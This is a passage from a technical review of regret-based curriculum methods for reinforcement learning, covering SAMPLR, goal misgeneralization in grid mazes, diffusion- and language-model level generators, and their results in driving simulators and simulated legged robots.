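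Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a game where an agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicks open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent can't see which. The apple is correct 70 percent of the time and earns a reward of 3, while the banana is correct the other 30 percent and earns 10. Always eating the banana therefore earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple. Robust PLR's teacher kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and its students did worse than those trained on random levels.

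The simplest remedy, called naive grounding, is to let the teacher choose the rooms but draw the correct fruit at its true odds. This worked well in the fruit game, where the hidden fact matters only at the end, but on an icy road it would prevent the teacher from giving the driver extra practice on ice.

### How SAMPLR corrects the odds

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the teacher choose icy levels but corrects what the student learns from them. In the icy version of the car racing game, each time step works as follows:

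1. The car is on a track that the teacher chose, which may have far more ice than usual.
2. The program calculates how likely ice is on the rest of the track, given the true odds and the tiles the car has already crossed.
3. It copies the car's exact position and motion into a second simulator and redraws the ice ahead at those odds.
4. The student chooses an action, and the second simulator calculates the reward and the next state.
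5. The student learns from this "fictitious" result instead of the one on the original track.

The true share of ice varied from track to track. If the car has crossed 20 tiles and 4 had ice, the estimate for the tiles ahead rises from the usual 6 percent to (1 + 4)/(16 + 20), or about 14 percent. If 12 had ice, it rises to 36 percent. The driver can learn to be careful after crossing a lot of ice without assuming that every track is icy.

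The table shows average returns on the Formula One tracks over 10 training runs:

| Ice on the track | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At 40 percent ice, naive grounding had an average return of 75, less than half of SAMPLR's. Under the usual conditions, the two methods performed equally well. The extra practice on ice therefore helped on icy tracks without hurting performance on ordinary ones. But at 60 percent ice, SAMPLR's return was about zero, so the driver was far from mastering such tracks.

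SAMPLR took 42 hours to train, compared with 24 for the other methods. It needs a simulator resettable to any state and the true odds of the hidden condition. A wrong estimate of those odds brings back the original problem. If a developer believes that 1 percent of roads are icy when the true figure is 5 percent, the robot will estimate a 4 percent chance of ice on a shiny road instead of 17 percent. With a penalty of 50, it will drive fast when it should slow down.

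Knowing the correct odds of a hazard doesn't guarantee caution either. SAMPLR trains the robot to choose the action with the highest average return given what it has observed, so with 5 percent of floors slippery, the robot would stop only if the penalty for slipping exceeded 190.

SAMPLR doesn't solve stagnation, because it assumes that the teacher keeps choosing every kind of level that occurs in reality. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* points out that this assumption fails when the teacher concentrates on levels with irreducible regret.

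### Realistic levels and better information

Later work has used real-world data to choose levels. *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) matched a navigating robot's training tasks to those it would meet in the real world. The robot's success rate was 6.8 percent higher than with a leading curriculum method and 6.5 percent higher than with a curriculum designed by experts. *ADEPT* (2025) generates terrain with a diffusion model that has learned what realistic terrain looks like. But it still adjusts the terrain according to how the policy performs, so a hidden condition could become more or less common in training than it is outdoors, even if each level is realistic.

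Developers can also use the simulator's hidden facts to train an expert policy, which a second policy copies using only the robot's sensors. This has the same problem as regret. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) explains that the copy can learn only the average of the expert's actions. If 10 percent of floors are slippery, the expert crosses only the other 90 percent, so a robot that copies it crosses 90 percent of the time whether or not the floor is slippery. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) reduces this problem by penalising the expert for actions that the copy can't reproduce.

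If the observations don't reveal a fact that the expert relies on, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends that the robot learn a robust response or get more sensors. A robot can sometimes also discover the missing fact by acting. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), a robot trained in simulation starts with a general estimate of an object's hidden physics and updates it after each attempt. The estimate it formed from three failed attempts to open one door greatly improved its performance on a different-looking door that opened the same way.

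A robot that fails to open a door does little harm, but one that fails to cross a slippery floor may injure someone. It would need a safer way to test the floor, such as braking gently at walking pace, and the simulator would have to model what the robot can learn from that test.

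## Do regret-based teachers find rare hazards?

Regret-based teachers can find rare hazards and give the student far more practice on them than random training does. This works only if the simulator sometimes produces the hazard and the regret score is high when it does. The best evidence comes from grid mazes, where most regret-based methods handled levels too rare for random training, though one common kind of score failed. Newer methods use diffusion models and language models to build levels that a random generator would rarely or never produce.

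### A thousandth of the practice

If one training level in a thousand contains a spill, a robot trained with domain randomization gets about a thousandth of its practice on spills, and 77 percent of batches of 256 levels contain none.

Spills also barely affect the average return, which training maximises. If a robot that ignores spills loses 100 points on each one, its average falls by only 0.1. If watching for spills slows the robot enough to lose 0.2 points on every level without a spill, the policy with the highest average return ignores them. Even if watching doesn't slow the robot at all, random variation in training can easily hide a gain of 0.1.

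*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* warns that such policies can fail catastrophically in rarely sampled conditions where safety was possible. Its method found a rare overtaking manoeuvre by training on unsolved levels. Rare failures also make testing harder, because random trials are an inefficient way to estimate a very small chance of failure (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*).

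A replay teacher can replay rare levels far more often than random sampling produces them. Suppose it has drawn 100,000 random levels, 100 of them with spills, and its buffer holds 4,000 levels. If the robot has high regret on the spill levels and little elsewhere, they take the top 100 ranks. Under the PLR formula with β = 1 and no weight on staleness, the spill levels then make up about 58 percent of replays, compared with 0.1 percent of the random levels.

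### When a rare level exposes the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests this effect on the related problem of goal misgeneralization, in which a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that usually coincided with the intended goal in training. For example, a mouse that nearly always finds cheese in the top left corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still navigates well but goes to the corner anyway.

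In the paper, a level is "distinguishing" if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels. The dangerous case is α close to 0 and β close to 1.

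Two theorems compare the training objectives, with returns between 0 and 1 and a policy that can observe the whole level:

- **Highest average return.** If α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the best average training return pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. Its average return there is more than βC below the best possible.
- **Minimax regret.** Any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum has an average return within ε of the best possible, on every mix of levels in the simulator.

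The first proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. The second proof uses the fact that a policy that can see the whole level can act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, however rare.

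Suppose α is 0.001 and ε is 0.01. Random training may accept a policy that earns no return on distinguishing levels, while minimax regret training allows a loss of at most 0.01 on each. This comparison somewhat favors minimax regret, because getting within 0.01 of the best return on every level is much harder than doing so on average. The first theorem also shows only that random training could accept a bad policy, not that it will produce one.

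### Three mazes with misleading cues

The researchers tested both kinds of training in three grid worlds, each with a proxy goal:

| Environment | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
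| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests |

Only the true goal earned a reward. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs one key for each chest, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting spares.

The researchers compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10, then tested the policies on distinguishing levels. ACCEL could make edited copies of a distinguishing level, but its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

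Each regret-based method used one of two scores. "Max-latest", similar to MaxMC, subtracts the student's current average return on a level from the highest return it has ever had on that level. "Oracle-latest" replaces that highest return with the best possible return, which a graph algorithm calculates.

### How rare could the levels be?

Domain randomization needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10 percent of its training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish. With fewer, its policies did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones.

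In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1 percent of new levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did best and was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, including one in 100,000. Judging by the training settings, it drew roughly 1.6 million new levels per run in the cheese mazes, so only about 16 would have been distinguishing at that share. Editing let it fill the buffer with variations on those few.

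The teachers chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them in every case except Keys and Chests with max-latest. As these levels became rarer in the generator, they made up a smaller share of the teachers' choices, and every method except ACCEL with exact regret eventually failed. Robust PLR with max-latest was the least robust overall.

Training longer with domain randomization was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, at a share of one in 1,000, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

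Worst-case training failed even on ordinary levels. For most training mixes in Cheese in the Corner, about 80 percent of the levels that worst-case training stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of the generator's ordinary levels.

The exact thresholds probably don't apply to other tasks. In the main tests of Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's observation encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When it encoded both once, even domain randomization was fairly robust with a small share of counterexamples. Domain randomization needed more counterexamples when the misleading cue was more conspicuous, while results for the regret-based methods changed little.

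### Why one score missed the rare levels

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with max-latest did worse than domain randomization. Like MaxMC, max-latest misses levels on which the student has never done well, and the student is unlikely to do well by chance when there are only three chests.

Suppose the best policy collects all three chests on a distinguishing level, but the student spends its time on keys and has never collected more than one chest. If it now always collects one chest, max-latest estimates its regret as 0, although the true regret is about 2. On an ordinary level where the student has once collected three chests and averages 2.5, the estimate is 0.5, so the teacher prefers the ordinary level. The researchers suspect that ACCEL's flexibility worsened this problem because it could produce more of the levels that the biased estimate ranked highly.

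The same error could hide a physical hazard. If a robot has hit every pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van, its best return on those levels comes from a collision, so the score would stay low even if braking earlier would have prevented the collisions.

### From cheese to spills

Regret-based teachers should also increase the share of training levels with rare physical hazards, because the effect depends only on regret. A robot that drives through a visible spill has high regret, like a mouse that runs to an empty corner when the cheese is elsewhere, because it could have done much better. In one test, the rare levels placed the cheese only near the corner, and some regret-based policies still learned to find it anywhere in the maze. Training on a few kinds of spill might similarly help a robot handle others.

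Training robots is harder in other ways. The mouse could see the entire maze, whereas a robot may not see a hazard in time. The study also assumes that the reward is correct on rare levels, and acknowledges that this may not hold. If the designer forgot to penalise splashing a passer-by, for example, practising on more puddles would not teach the robot to avoid splashing people. Missing the cheese harms nobody, so these tests contain no trade-off like the one between speed and injury.

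The generator must also be able to produce the hazard. If an accident requires a wet floor, a heavy load and a child running, and each independently appears on 1 percent of levels, all three occur together on one level in a million. Edits can add them one at a time, but only if the intermediate levels already have high regret. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it prevented misgeneralization even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels, because the designer had supplied the missing situation through the edits. DEGen, from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, extends the range of levels the generator can produce by building each level as the student moves through it.

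### ADD: steering a generator towards regret

Another approach is to build high-regret levels directly. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, do this with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a finished sample by removing a little noise at a time. Their method, ADD, works as follows:

1. Before the student starts training, the diffusion model learns to imitate 10 million random levels.
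2. To make a new level, the model starts from noise. At each step, it moves towards something that resembles a random level and also towards higher estimated regret.
3. The student trains on the finished levels.
4. A second network, the environment critic, uses the student's returns to update its predictions of how the student will do on any level. The program then returns to step 2.

The direction of each step is

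∇ log u(θₜ) + ω ∇ regret(π, θₜ),

where θₜ is the partly noisy level, u measures how common such levels are under random generation, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. The second gradient shows how to change walls or obstacles to raise the regret. Ordinary regret scores have no such gradient, because they come from playing the level in a simulator. The critic does, because it is a neural network that takes the level itself as input.

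With exact guidance, a level appears with probability proportional to

u(θ) exp(ω × regret(π, θ)).

How much ADD can multiply a rare hazard depends on ω and the hazard's regret. The maze experiments used ω = 5 and returns between 0 and 1, so a level with a regret of 1 becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as common relative to a level with none. If spills appear on one random level in 1,000 and only those levels have regret, their share rises to about 13 percent. If they appear on one in a million, their share rises to only about 0.015 percent. Increasing ω raises the multiplier but reduces variety. The share of test mazes solved fell from 85 percent at ω = 5 to 64 percent at ω = 40 and 47 percent at ω = 80.

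### What the critic can miss

The critic predicts the whole distribution of the student's returns on a level. In the mazes, ADD estimates regret as the average of the best 15 percent of predicted returns minus the average of all of them. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the critic is accurate, the estimates on a solvable level are:

| Student's success rate | True regret | ADD's estimate |
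|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 |

The estimate is accurate for moderately hard levels but fails for hazards that the student almost never survives. Chance also inflates it, as it does in PAIRED. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no tight bound on the error and no guarantee that training converges.

### ADD in mazes and on rough ground

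The researchers compared the methods on 12 test mazes and six BipedalWalker courses, with five training runs each and the same number of simulation steps. They took PAIRED's walker result from earlier work.

| Training method | Mazes solved | BipedalWalker: mean return |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 59% | −3 |
| Domain randomization | 64% | 30 |
| Robust PLR | 63% | 115 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 72% | 72 |
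| ADD without regret guidance | 63% | 69 |
| ADD | 85% | 150 |

The guidance accounts for ADD's advantage in the mazes, since the unguided version did no better than training on random levels. Part of ADD's lead over robust PLR and ACCEL arises because training was measured in simulation steps, some of which those methods use only to score levels. With half as many steps, which roughly equalised the number of policy updates, ADD tied with ACCEL in the mazes at 72 percent and still averaged a return of 127 on the walker courses. ACCEL's walker return was about twice as high in its own developers' tests, so the walker ranking may depend on the training setup.

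On the walker courses, ADD's levels became easier during training because most random courses were too hard for the robot to learn from. The guidance corrected the generator's bias but didn't search for rare dangers, and neither experiment measured performance on a rare hazard. Cho and colleagues later reported that TRACED beat ADD in both environments. In the mazes, 10,000 policy updates took about 14 hours with TRACED and 22 with ADD.

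### Dreaming in Code: levels written by a language model

ADD can still only change the settings in a level's description. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a language model instead writes each level as a Python program, which can set the starting conditions, the goal and many of the rules. The researchers tested this method, DiCode, on the survival game Craftax.

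DiCode keeps an archive of levels and the student's success rate on each. It creates a new level in four steps:

1. It selects a parent level that the student solves at least half the time and whose existing offspring, if any, all have success rates below 25 percent.
2. The language model reads the parent's description and the student's results, then describes a new level in words.
3. The model turns that description into code.
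4. The program runs the code briefly and discards it if it fails.

DiCode selects parent levels for skills that the student has but that no offspring has yet built on successfully. Among eligible parents, the chance of selection is proportional to learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. If two parents have success rates of 90 and 60 percent, their learnabilities are 0.09 and 0.24, so DiCode picks the second about 73 percent of the time. Because DiCode selects by learnability, it is a test of generating levels with code rather than of regret as an objective.

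The student spends 20 percent of its training on the ordinary game and the rest on new and archived levels. Completing a level's goal earns a large bonus. Without this bonus, the student collected easy rewards and ignored the goal, so the program couldn't determine whether a level was too hard.

DiCode's average return across eight training runs was 48.6 after 2 billion steps. The strongest alternative, ordinary training with no teacher, averaged 41.6. PLR, SFL and domain randomization could vary only the random seed, which changed the terrain but not the rules or the starting equipment.

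The largest differences were in situations that students rarely reached. DiCode's students entered the dungeon's second floor in 32 percent of episodes, compared with 9 percent for the best alternative. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15 percent of episodes and a gnome archer in 11 percent, while no other method's students defeated either. Writing levels as code helps because a level can start the student close to a danger with the equipment it needs, so the student can practise without surviving the whole game first.

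The researchers removed or weakened parts of the method to see which mattered:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Medium-sized language model | 45.9 |
| Small language model | 44.4 |
| Model chooses only the goal | 42.8 |
| Model receives no parent level or student results | 41.1 |

When the language model got no feedback on the student, training on its levels worked no better than ordinary training. Choosing parents at random barely changed the average return, but success against gnome warriors fell to 0.6 percent. The average return could therefore stay about the same even when the student failed to learn the rarest skills, as it could with the spills.

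For a robot, the equivalent would be a program that puts a spill just around a corner or has a child run out from behind a trolley. DiCode can change how the game's existing parts interact, but it cannot add physics that the engine lacks. It also needs a new programming interface for each simulator.

### Starting from hazards that have already occurred

Other recent systems also use language models to build training scenarios. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, which compete in a zero-sum game. A weaker language model produced simpler environments and weaker policies. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent to build 3D scenes and adapt them as the student improves, which works better than training in fixed scenes.

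*F4R* (2026) starts from a robot's real failures. It reconstructs each failure in simulation, varies relevant details such as an object's position, and rejects versions that make the task impossible. This can add a hazard that no generator would have produced, but only if the simulator can reproduce it and only after the robot has failed once. F4R also gives every reconstructed failure the same share of training, regardless of its frequency or severity, so a dropped cup would get as much practice as a collision with a person.

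## Have these methods improved driving policies?

Regret-based teachers have made driving policies learn faster in simulation, but it is much less clear that the finished policies are safer. In the largest study, the teacher cut training time by 77 percent. However, policies trained on random scenes in the same simulator also reach very low collision rates if they train for long enough. None of the three main studies put a policy in a real car.

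### Adjusting the traffic at an intersection

Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving*, describe their work as the first use of unsupervised environment design for driving. They used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics and physics. The student saw the road from above and had to follow a route through an intersection. The teacher controlled these settings:

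- whether the route went straight, left or right
- the number of other vehicles and their target speed
- whether the other drivers kept a safe distance
- whether they obeyed traffic lights

The method follows REPAIRED but has no antagonist. It scores each scenario by maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), and a standard optimisation program steers the teacher towards high-scoring settings. Unlike REPAIRED, it trains the student on newly generated scenarios as well as replayed ones.

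The researchers compared this method with prioritized level replay (PLR) and domain randomization, using three training runs of 150,000 steps. Their teacher moved towards straight routes with fewer, more careful drivers, which suited a beginner. On 12 held-out scenarios, all three methods did about equally well at first. Later in training, performance dropped less with the two regret-based methods than with domain randomization.

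These are modest gains, and they concern progress rather than safety. The reward at each step was

(progress along the route) + min(speed / target speed, 1).

A crash therefore reduced the student's reward only through lost progress and speed, and regret did not measure any injury. Brunnbauer and colleagues report no collision rates for this comparison.

### Editing scenarios drawn as graphs

In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) applied ACCEL to CARLA intersections without traffic lights and measured collisions. The student drove using camera images and readings of its own motion.

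The teacher represents each scenario as a graph. Points at regular intervals along the road can hold the student's car, another vehicle, an obstacle such as a parked car, or nothing. Links between the points record the road layout and each vehicle's destination, desired speed and distance from the centre of the lane. The teacher makes two random edits at a time. Each edit can move the student's destination, change a vehicle's type or speed, or add or remove a vehicle. The teacher then scores the edited scenarios by positive value loss (PVL).

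The table shows the share of test drives that ended in a collision, at intersections the student had never seen. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum allowed.

| Traffic density | Fixed set of scenarios | Domain randomization | Edited scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 29% | 20% |
| 75% | 67% | 45% | 32% |
| 100% | 83% | 65% | 44% |

Nearly all the drives without a crash succeeded, so success with edited scenarios ranged from 80 percent in light traffic to 56 percent in the heaviest. The student averaged about 2.3 metres per second, compared with about 2.1 for the student from domain randomization, so slower driving does not explain its results. It still crashed in a fifth of its easiest tests, which is far from safe.

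Part of the advantage may come from faster learning early in training. At 75 percent traffic density, policies trained on the edited scenarios had a 58 percent success rate after one million updates, compared with 25 percent for domain randomization. After two million updates, the rates were 68 and 55 percent. Domain randomization had gained 12 points over the last 250,000 updates, while the edited scenarios had gained 2. The lead also narrowed in the heaviest traffic, from 38 points to 21, although domain randomization had stopped improving there. The study reports no figures for how much results vary between training runs.

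The teacher also gradually added vehicles until its scenarios were more crowded than the random ones. Some of the improvement in heavy traffic could therefore come from extra practice in it, which a designer could provide without a regret score. Abouelazm and colleagues did not test this possibility.

### Replaying recorded traffic

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) compared regret scores with simple rules of that kind on a much larger scale. The study used GPUDrive, which simulates hundreds of traffic scenes at once without realistic graphics. The scenes come from nine-second recordings of real traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The simulation leaves out pedestrians and cyclists.

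Training uses self-play, in which one policy drives up to 64 cars in a scene, each acting on its own view of the surroundings. Each car must reach the place where its recorded counterpart ended up. The teacher cannot build or edit scenes, so it uses PLR to choose among the recordings.

The researchers tested seven scores. Four were existing ones: the original PLR score, PVL, MaxMC and learnability, with p as the share of cars in the scene that reach their goals. They added three:

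- **Strict learnability** counts a car as successful only if it reaches its goal without a collision or leaving the road.
- **Position realism** measures how far each car strays from the recorded driver's path.
- **Action realism** measures how much its steering and acceleration differ from the recorded driver's.

With 1,000 training scenes, PLR reached 99 percent success on new scenes a billion steps sooner than domain randomization did, cutting training time by 77 percent. These figures imply that PLR needed about 0.3 billion steps instead of 1.3 billion, which saved roughly 30 hours on the graphics processor used. Updating PLR's scores took about 1 percent of the training time.

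| Training scenes | Scores behind the reported saving | Reduction in steps to reach 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | MaxMC and action realism | Over 55% |
| 80,000 | Learnability | 72% |

Koprulu and colleagues found that no score was best at every scale. MaxMC was the most reliable of the regret scores, while learnability was strongest with 80,000 scenes. The original PLR score barely beat domain randomization with 1,000 scenes. It uses the absolute size of prediction errors, so a crash raises a scene's score even if the policy can learn little from it.

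The simple rules favoured scenes with many cars, few cars, fast cars or widely spaced cars. With 1,000 scenes, PLR needed 66 percent less training than the rule favouring many cars. With 80,000 scenes, the same rule matched PLR, but this comparison used only two training runs. Learnability tends to favour nearly empty scenes, so the tie doesn't show that crowding is what makes a scene useful for training. Learnability is 0.25 when one car out of two fails, but only about 0.05 when one out of 20 fails.

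MaxMC's success is surprising, because Rutherford and colleagues had found that it filled the buffer with levels the robot had already mastered. It may have succeeded here because the score had less influence. Koprulu and colleagues kept every scene in the buffer and set the temperature β to 2 or 4. At β = 2, the 100 top-ranked scenes out of 1,000 get about 30 percent of the score-based replays. At the 0.3 used in earlier maze experiments, the top scene alone would get 87 percent. The results show that a mild preference for useful scenes speeds up learning. The experiments don't test the minimax regret guarantee, which assumes the teacher always picks the scenes with the highest regret.

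### When a car can crash and still succeed

In this simulator, an episode continues after a collision, so a car can hit another and still reach its goal. Ordinary learnability counts that as a success, but strict learnability does not. If all ten cars in a scene reach their goals but three hit something on the way, ordinary learnability is 1 × 0 = 0, so the scene drops to the bottom of the ranking. Strict learnability is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which keeps the scene near the top.

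With 1,000 scenes, strict learnability alone was the slowest of the PLR scores. Early in training, averaging its ranking with MaxMC's worked at least as well as using either score alone. By the end of training, all these versions had collision and off-road rates near zero. The stricter measure changed which scenes the cars practised on, but the study doesn't show that it made the final policy safer.

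The score also leaves the reward unchanged. A car gains 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision. Ignoring discounting, a car that briefly hits another and then reaches its goal gets 0.25, while one that waits safely until time runs out gets 0. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, colliding still yields more reward than waiting if the car reaches its goal within about 2.8 seconds of the collision. If those are the only two options, waiting has positive regret, and a regret-based teacher would train the car to stop waiting.

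### High reward, unrealistic driving

PLR's policies also drove less like people. Koprulu and colleagues rated the final policies from the 1,000-scene experiment with Waymo's benchmark for simulated drivers, which gives higher scores to behaviour closer to recorded human driving.

| Driver | Overall realism, all cars using the policy | Off-road score, all cars using the policy | Off-road score, other cars replaying recordings |
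|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| PLR with position realism | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PLR with strict learnability | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| PLR with learnability | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Choosing scenes by realism did not produce realistic driving, because the realism score affects only which scenes the policy practises on. The reward has no term for smooth driving or obeying speed limits. Choosing scenes this way still sped up training, probably because a car that strays far from the recorded path early on is usually in a difficult scene.

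The researchers think domain randomization did better because it samples uniformly, which keeps it closer to the recorded mix of traffic. But the off-road scores may also indicate a safety problem. Recorded drivers almost never leave the road, so a low score probably means the trained cars left it more often.

### Faster learning or fewer crashes?

The near-zero collision rates come from an easy test. Waymo withholds most of each recording in its public test set, so the goals there are only about one second of driving away, which leaves a car little time to crash.

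Random sampling also does well in this simulator. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained on uniformly sampled scenes with the same reward. On 10,000 new scenes, 99.8 percent of cars reached their goals, 0.4 percent collided and 0.3 percent left the road. Gigaflow, another self-play system, also generates its scenarios at random. Its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or off-road incidents, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). A teacher may therefore save computing time without lowering the final crash rate.

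A teacher could make a bigger difference in rare situations. Cornelisse and colleagues found at least one failure in about 9 percent of scenes, and their cars crashed roughly once every 30 minutes. The worst failures often happened in roundabouts, tight corners and crowded intersections. When the researchers placed goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, success fell from 100 to 53.5 percent. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those scenes brought it back to 100 percent. PLR could give the cars this practice only if the recordings contained such scenes.

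However, focusing on too few scenes can slow early learning. When Koprulu and colleagues cut the buffer from 1,000 scenes to 100, collision and off-road rates stayed higher for the first 600 policy updates because the cars got less practice on the many other scenes where they still made mistakes.

### Does a recording prove that a scene is solvable?

Cornelisse and colleagues assume that every car can reach its goal because a human driver did so in the recording. The recording is good but imperfect evidence that all the cars can succeed together. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024), in *GPUDrive*, found that about 2 percent of goals were unreachable because of map errors, such as a car park exit labelled as a solid road edge. Their simulator makes those cars repeat their recorded movements. Without this, a two-car scene with one unreachable goal could keep the maximum learnability of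 0.25 forever.

Self-play creates a harder problem because the other cars no longer follow the recording. One of them may swerve in front of another car, leaving it too little time to avoid a crash. The scene is still solvable if all the cars drive well, but the car that was cut off cannot solve it alone.

This also changes what a regret score measures. Suppose a car once merged because another slowed down to let it in. The other car now keeps its speed, and the first can only wait until time runs out. MaxMC still compares the first car's expected return with that earlier success, so the score is high even though the car is doing the best it can. The high score still reflects a real weakness in the shared policy, since the other car could learn to give way.

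*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) warns that PLR's regret estimates become inaccurate under self-play because the other players keep changing. Its method stores earlier copies of the policy, each with its own buffer of levels, and looks for the pair of level and opponent with the highest regret. In the paper's example, choosing the level and the opponent separately gives a regret of 0.4, while the best pair gives 0.6. But the method's guarantees cover only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which excludes traffic because both drivers lose in a crash.

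Koprulu and colleagues observe that when some cars improve, their new paths create conflicts for others, especially in dense traffic. Scenes therefore stay useful for longer, but their scores go out of date quickly. They raised the temperature partly so that outdated scores would matter less.

### Making the teacher show a way out

A teacher can instead prove that a particular encounter was avoidable. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, reward a teacher for causing crashes that it can avoid itself:

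1. The teacher drives some of the cars and tries to make the student's cars crash.
2. The program restarts the scene and replays the teacher's actions exactly.
3. The teacher takes over the student's cars and tries to avoid a collision.
4. It earns a reward if the student crashed and it did not, with a further reward for realistic driving.

Without the replay, the teacher could drive aggressively at the student and then give way to itself. Some trials reverse the order of the two runs. Zhang and colleagues report significantly fewer collisions in both ordinary and rare scenarios. However, the teacher has data identifying the hostile cars and their targets, so its escape may depend on information the student lacks.

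Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, use a rule-based expert driver to identify unavoidable crashes, which they say can make the student overly cautious or cause training to collapse. Their generator learns to favour scenarios in which the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of the route. The program then prioritises those it predicts the current student is likely to fail. This reduced training steps by up to 40.6 percent and lowered the collision rate in both normal and hostile traffic.

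The expert has access to every other vehicle's future path, so it can brake for a car still hidden behind a van. A scenario it solves may therefore be impossible for a student that cannot detect the car until it comes into view.

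## Have they worked for robots with legs and arms, in simulation and on hardware?

Regret-based teachers have helped simulated legged robots, but the gains over domain randomization vary widely, and a simple hand-designed curriculum often works equally well. Researchers who train policies for physical legged robots usually choose levels in other ways, such as by how fast the robot is improving or how likely it is to hit its legs on something. None of the studies below ran a policy trained with PAIRED, robust PLR or ACCEL on a physical robot.

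### Weaker motors and stronger gravity

Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on one simulated robot, the hopper. *Beyond Discrete Environments* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven training methods on six bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a half-cheetah, an ant, a swimmer, a hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Each level set gravity and motor strength within 30 percent of their normal values, except that the swimmer's levels varied the thickness of the fluid instead of gravity.

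The researchers then tested the policies under three harder settings. The table averages scores over the six bodies. For each body, a score of 1 is the highest average any method reached under normal conditions. CLUTR is a version of PAIRED whose teacher chooses levels using a compressed description that a separate network learns beforehand.

| Training method | Motors 22% weaker | Motors 45% weaker, gravity 11% stronger | Motors 45% weaker, gravity 33% stronger |
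|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| PLR | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Robust PLR | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| ACCEL | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| PAIRED | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| REPAIRED | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| CLUTR | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

ACCEL had the highest average on every test. Its lead over domain randomization was under 0.02 on the easiest test, which stayed within the training range, and about 0.09 on the hardest. PAIRED scored below domain randomization in 17 of the 18 combinations of body and test.

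Each score comes from five trained copies of the policy, and Chang and colleagues do not report how much the copies' scores varied, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. They also found no clear trend in the gravity and motor settings that the teachers chose during training, so a visible progression from easy to hard settings does not explain ACCEL's results.

### Five quadrupeds that walk blind

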